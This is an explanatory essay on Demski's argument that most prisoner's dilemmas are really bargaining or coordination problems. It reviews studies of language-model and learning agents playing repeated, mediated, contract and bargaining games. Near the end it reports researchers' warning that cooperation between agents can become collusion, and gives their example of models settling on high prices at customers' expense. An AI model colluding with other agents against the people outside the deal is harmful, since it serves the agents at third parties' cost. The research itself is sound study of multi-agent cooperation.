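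The rule would help Alice and Bob with their incompatible demands. Suppose Bob thinks 2 each is fair, and Alice thinks she should get 2⅓ and Bob 1⅓. Bob will accept less than 2 only if Alice also gets less than 2, and Alice will accept less than 2⅓ only if Bob gets less than 1⅓. If Alice cooperates in about five rounds out of nine and Bob in about seven, they can get very close to 2 for her and 1⅓ for him. They waste some of the possible payoff, but both do better than the 1 they would get from grim trigger. Alice's demand gains her nothing, because full cooperation would also have given her 2.

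In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each player exactly what the other considers their fair share, which wastes slightly less than Yudkowsky's rule. A reader objected that a spiteful player could then cut the other's share without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a player who insists on moving away from fairness gets less with each step.

Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of fairness rather than supplying one, since two people's payoffs have no common scale on which to split them equally. He then asks how to use it. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post that generalises the proposal, also starts from a set of outcomes that each player regards as fair. Players whose ideas of fairness differ will always fall short of the best deals, but Demski points out that they get closer as their ideas converge.

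### Is there an obvious fair point?

In Alice and Bob's dilemma, full cooperation stands out because it treats them equally and gives them the highest total. Schelling found that people are good at converging on an option that stands out. When he asked pairs to name the same positive number without conferring, most people chose 1. Similarly, most participants in the repeated dilemmas in the previous section played tit for tat, grim trigger or constant defection, and none of these strategies requires more cooperation from the other player than it gives. The folk theorem implies that a repeated symmetric dilemma has countless equilibria, but people seem to consider very few of them.

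Demski accepts that full cooperation is the natural choice in this artificial game, but replies that real situations are less symmetric. Suppose Bob's cooperation is worth 4 points to Alice, while hers is still worth only 2 to him. If both always cooperate, she gains 3 points over mutual defection and he gains 1. If she always cooperates and he does so three-fifths of the time, they each gain 1.4. Alice can reasonably argue for equal effort, and Bob for equal gains. Demski's claim that most stag hunts are Schelling problems therefore depends more on such differences between people than on the folk theorem.

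Symmetry doesn't guarantee a fair outcome either. Schelling Pub is symmetric, but on any one evening somebody has to go to their second choice. Friends who meet every week can take turns and average 15 points each. A difference between the players sometimes helps them agree. In Chicken, both may expect the player with slightly more to gain to get their way.

### Side payments and concern for others

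Another commenter complained that all three games leave out the fact that people in real life can almost always compensate each other, if only with thanks, and almost always care about each other.

If Alice and Bob could give each other points, they would do best to cooperate all the time and divide the total of 4. This would end the waste but also widen the range of possible deals. Alice could get almost 3 while Bob got slightly more than 1, whereas without transfers she could get at most 2.5. In Schelling Pub, the friend who gets their way could buy the drinks. If the drinks were worth 5 points, both friends would end up with 15.

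Game theorists would reply that the payoffs should already include concern for others. If the numbers stand for money instead, suppose Alice values each of Bob's points at a fraction w of her own. Cooperating lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises Bob's by 2, which she values at 2w, so she will cooperate even in a single round when w is above 1/2. In Schelling Pub, she values an evening with Bob at the Xavier at 20 + 10w and one at the Yggdrasil at 10 + 20w, so she prefers the Xavier until w reaches 1. Moderate concern for others is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma but leaves the friends disagreeing about where to meet, which favours Demski's view that the difficulty lies in agreeing on how to cooperate.

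### How common are Schelling problems?

A LessWrong reviewer checked the "most" in Demski's title against five examples from Wikipedia's page on the prisoner's dilemma and judged that four fit Demski's claim.

Climate negotiations fit the argument because countries meet repeatedly and the terms favour some over others, as an amendment on coal did at the Glasgow talks. The nuclear arms race fits because the superpowers had to settle how many weapons, and which ones, each could keep. The reviewer also counted personal relationships, except for abusive ones that a partner cannot or will not leave. Doping in sport fits only for the people who write the rules, who have to bargain over matters such as medical exemptions. An athlete deciding whether to take drugs faces a prisoner's dilemma with penalties. Advertising was the exception because the law generally forbids rivals to collude, even though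 both might save money by advertising less.

Five cases scored by one reviewer are weak evidence, and the reviewer set no criteria in advance. The reviewer nearly gave doping half a point instead of a full one, and could have reached the opposite verdict on advertising, since the rivals compete year after year and can see each other's adverts. By Demski's reasoning, they could sustain an equilibrium with less advertising and lack only a lawful way to agree on it. Famous examples from an encyclopaedia may also differ from the situations that people ordinarily call prisoner's dilemmas.

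In case studies of international talks on arms, trade and finance, Fearon found that governments often had at least as much trouble deciding who would back down as they had with the fear of cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for instance, found little sign that fear of broken promises had hampered the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. But Fearon warns that governments rarely bargain seriously over a deal they do not expect to be able to enforce, so researchers who study serious negotiations will miss the cases in which enforcement was the obstacle. His evidence therefore supports Demski's claim that most stag hunts are Schelling problems, which concerns situations where cooperation could last, but it does little to show how common those situations are.

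## Do AI agents face the same two problems?

Demski's post touches on AI only through players who learn how others think by reading each other's source code. Researchers have since had AI agents play many of the games he compares. None of the studies described here set out to test his argument, but some bear on whether agents manage to cooperate when cooperation could last, and others on whether they can agree on how to cooperate.

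### Players who can read each other's code

Suppose Alice and Bob each write a program to play a single round of their prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other before it moves. Alice's program cooperates if Bob's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If Bob submits the same program, both get 2. Neither gains by switching, because any other program would face a defector and get at most 1, so cooperation is stable even though the game is played only once. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in a 2004 paper.

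But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and so are many lopsided pairs. Alice's program could cooperate with probability two-thirds while Bob's always cooperates, with each set to defect if the other's code is not exactly as agreed. Alice would average 2⅓ and Bob 1⅓, as in the extortion example in the previous section, but without any repetition. If Alice and Bob each submit a program written for the deal that favours them, neither program finds the code it requires, and both defect. Transparency therefore makes deals enforceable but doesn't determine which deal to make.

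### Four ways to sustain cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the claim that most prisoner's dilemmas are stag hunts. Six language models played four one-shot dilemmas against one another, making over 50,000 decisions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. One dilemma has exactly Alice and Bob's payoffs. The others are a public goods game for three players, a trust game between an investor and a business, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers can undercut each other's prices.

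The researchers then added one of four mechanisms to each game:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but players can see a new partner's record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's past partners.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their move to a mediator, whose plan everyone knows in advance.
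- **Contracts:** players can sign an agreement to pay one another depending on what each of them does.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that these mechanisms can sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. The proofs use variants of grim trigger. They add that everyone defecting is still an equilibrium in the modified dilemmas. The games therefore have both the good and the bad equilibrium that Demski's comparison with the stag hunt requires.

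With repetition, Alice would need to be 25 per cent sure that Bob will cooperate before trying it herself, but mediation and contracts can remove that risk. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but defects for a player who delegates alone. By delegating, Alice gets 2 instead of 1 if Bob also delegates, and does no worse than by defecting if he doesn't. Or suppose they can sign a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other 2 points. Once both have signed, Alice gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever Bob does. If he refuses to sign, she loses nothing.

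The table gives the models' average payoffs over the four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation of users switching to whichever models earn more. It started with equal shares of the six models and ran for 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
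| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected, and selection removed the few that didn't. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured cooperation, as expected in a stag hunt where enough players already hunt stag. The starting mix probably matters, because defection is still an equilibrium and a population that began with mostly defectors could have kept defecting.

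The average for repetition combines very different scores from different games. On the same scale, the models scored about 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.89 in the trust game, but only 0.33 in the public goods game and 0.36 in the traveller's dilemma. In the last two games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition did almost as well as mediation (0.83) and contracts (0.84).

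Reputation worked poorly, although in theory its fuller version can sustain cooperation as well as the other mechanisms do. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. They also cooperated less when another round was more likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

As a baseline, the researchers also had the models play a stag hunt. With no mechanism, the models averaged 3.67 points out of 5, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to hunt stag. Selection raised the average to 5, and both forms of reputation raised it to about 4.9 without selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff is 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation, the average under the two forms of reputation was only about 1.4. Duffy and Fehr's students also cooperated more in a stag hunt than in a dilemma when their partners kept changing. For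 both models and people, a dilemma with changing partners can have a cooperative equilibrium, yet cooperation can still be much harder to achieve than in a true stag hunt.

### Who chose the contract?

The success of contracts is weaker evidence that agents can agree on terms, because the experiment gave them a procedure for choosing terms. Each model proposed a contract, then the models voted on the proposals and could sign only the winner. Tewolde and colleagues explain that without a vote, similar proposals would have left the agents with a severe coordination problem. They used the same procedure for mediators. The researchers had therefore largely solved what Demski considers the hard part.

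Even so, the contracts did not always divide the gains evenly. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 if everyone defects and 1.5 if everyone contributes. Under contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. These averages are imprecise because the researchers ran each combination of models only three times, but they show how payments can shift gains from one player to another. The researchers also cite earlier work in which some kinds of contract eliminate the inefficient equilibria but can leave the gains unequally divided. Such a contract would solve the stag hunt but give the players more reason to argue over its terms.

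### One word before the hunt

If a stag hunt is only a problem of trust, a little communication should help. Madmoun and Lahlou tested this with groups of four language models (*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, 2025). Each model got 10 points if all four hunted stag. If any hunted hare, the hare hunters got 3 points each and the stag hunters got nothing. In some groups, each model could broadcast one word before choosing.

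In groups of four different models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), the word raised the rate of stag hunting from 0 to 48.3 per cent. Unfavourable odds do not explain the failure without it, because hunting stag has the higher expected payoff if there is more than a 30 per cent chance that all three companions will do so, or about 67 per cent for each if they choose independently. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so Aumann's reason for distrusting promises does not apply.

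Groups of two pairs from the same model families hunted stag 52.2 per cent of the time without the word and 50 per cent with it. But Madmoun and Lahlou also report that these groups coordinated perfectly when they could communicate, earning 30 points each. Earning that much in three rounds would require everyone to hunt stag every time, so the two results are hard to reconcile. In another test, GPT-4o and o1-preview went from no cooperation to perfect coordination.

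Communication had mixed effects in a public goods game with four players. Each player received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and could spend tokens to punish others after seeing their contributions. When the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out, communication raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens. Players in a group that neither contributed nor punished would each have kept 200. Agents that announced good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment.

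With a multiplier of 4, communication raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent. In a group of four, that multiplier returns every contributed token to the player who gave it, so players no longer lose anything by contributing. Communication worked best where there was no temptation to defect, which fits the commenter's distinction between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

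Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) make a formal argument that parallels Demski's claim about Schelling problems in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They define bargaining problems as the previous section does, and argue that research on cooperation between learning agents had mostly used games with a single obvious way to cooperate, but many real situations are bargaining problems.

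They are concerned with AI systems that different organisations train separately and then deploy. For example, two companies might each build a system to negotiate on their behalf without discussing which deals the systems should treat as fair. Each system could cooperate perfectly with copies of itself in testing and still fail to cooperate when it negotiates with the other. Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, one of the paper's co-authors, has also written about this problem of equilibrium selection.

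The paper's simplest example is a lopsided version of Schelling Pub:

| | Bob chooses B | Bob chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The total payoff is highest if both choose B, at 5 instead of 4. The lower of the two players' payoffs is highest if both choose S, at 2 instead of 1. A third rule is to maximise the product of the two average payoffs. Under this rule, the players decide between the two outcomes by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives Alice 3 and Bob 1.5 on average. All three rules are impartial, in that swapping the players' names would not change the result.

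In the original Schelling Pub, by contrast, any impartial rule can recommend a coin toss, which gives each friend an average of 15. Stastny and colleagues therefore regard symmetric games as easier. This supports the previous section's point that Demski's claim depends more on differences between the players than on the number of equilibria.

To test the idea, they trained pairs of simple learning agents and then paired agents from separate training runs. The separately trained agents still cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they often did not in repeated play of the game above. One of the algorithms, which takes account of how its opponent learns, had no explicit fairness rule. It settled on one equilibrium in some runs and the other in different runs, and agents from mismatched runs failed to coordinate.

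The other algorithm was a form of tit for tat for more complex games. Its agents learned to maximise a measure of fairness chosen by the researchers, and to punish a partner who departed from it. In one test, two agents move around a grid collecting coins, some of which they can collect only together. Collecting these coins produces the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more. An agent trained to avoid inequality will therefore sometimes let the worse-off agent take a coin alone, or take one itself if it is worse off. An agent trained to maximise the total can mistake this for cheating and punish it.

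On a scale where 1 is the best result under either rule, two agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82. When one maximised the total and the other also penalised inequality, they scored 0.12. But when they swapped rules, they scored 0.92, probably because each was then following the rule that favoured the other. If so, the danger arises when each side holds the idea of fairness that suits it, as Alice and Bob did when each demanded the larger share.

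### Flexible agents and stubborn ones

Stastny and colleagues then built "norm-adaptive" agents, which accept several fairness rules. If such an agent sees its partner following a different acceptable rule, it picks again at random from its own list instead of punishing. In the repeated game above, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common. In the coin game, making one of the mismatched agents norm-adaptive raised their score from 0.12 to 0.69.

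The drawback is that a flexible agent follows the only rule that a stubborn one accepts. Take the game above, ignoring the rounds the agents need to find each other. If both agents are flexible and equally likely to settle on either equilibrium, Alice averages 3 and Bob 1.5. If only Alice's agent is stubborn, she gets 4 and he gets 1. If only Bob's is stubborn, they get 2 each, which is better for him. If both are stubborn, they get nothing. Deciding which kind of agent to deploy is therefore a game of Chicken, like the choice between insisting and yielding in the previous section. Flexible agents yield completely to a stubborn partner, so they keep the reward for stubbornness that Yudkowsky's proposal was meant to remove.

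The experiments show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how often it would. The researchers chose the conflicting rules themselves and discarded some training runs in which agents learned a different rule from the intended one. The agents also knew each other's payoffs, which real negotiators often have reason to hide.

### Do language models bargain as well as they cooperate?

An early test with a language model used Battle of the Sexes, the textbook version of Schelling Pub. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not learn to take turns with a partner, although alternating is the obvious fair solution when the game repeats. It did better when the researchers had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

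*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest later comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Across ten prisoner's dilemma-type games, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination scores varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85.

This might suggest that models differ in their willingness to cooperate but are about equally good at coordinating, though the coordination score can't confirm it because it pools six games: two versions each of the stag hunt and Battle of the Sexes, a game of finding a focal point, and matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching. A model could get a middling score by reliably hunting stag but failing to agree on a pub, or the reverse.

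Affonso also concludes that more cooperative models do not demand less when they bargain. In games between models, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the total, regardless of how much the models cooperated elsewhere. If that is right, a model could be good at sustaining cooperation and still hold out for too much, as Demski's distinction implies. But the evidence is mixed. In one of the bargaining games, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Anthropic's models, which include the four most cooperative, demanded 32 to 41 per cent in this game, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. The game is also an easier test than the lopsided games of Stastny and colleagues, because an equal split stands out.

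The range of cooperation rates, from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, should also be read with care because the models faced different opponents. The 16 mostly smaller models played one another as well as scripted strategies, such as tit for tat and constant defection. The nine frontier models played only scripted opponents, once for each combination of game and opponent. How the models responded to an opponent's last move is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent defected, which is close to tit for tat. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected in both cases.

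Most of these games had ten rounds, and the models knew it, so perfectly rational players would have defected in every round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and 54 per cent in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Its cooperation collapsed at the end without unravelling back to the start, as people's typically does. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, when its opponent could no longer punish it. Affonso suggests that such models may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may instead have failed to reason backwards from the end.

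Results like these may not hold for models released since. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent for Gemini 3. Experience with one version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to how likely the next is to cooperate.

### What the games leave out

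In these experiments, the researchers wrote down the payoffs and usually gave the players a short list of moves. Agents negotiating a real contract would have to work out what the other side wants, and could invent terms. New terms might help them compromise, or give them more to disagree about. The experiments also cannot show how many of the situations agents will face are prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts or Schelling problems.

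The scores also don't count the effects on anyone outside the game. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion at the expense of others. Their own traveller's dilemma is an example. In it, two sellers each choose a price between 2 and 5, and the most cooperative outcome is for both to charge 5 instead of undercutting each other. With contracts and selection, the models reached that outcome and earned the top score, although customers would have been better off if the sellers had not cooperated.
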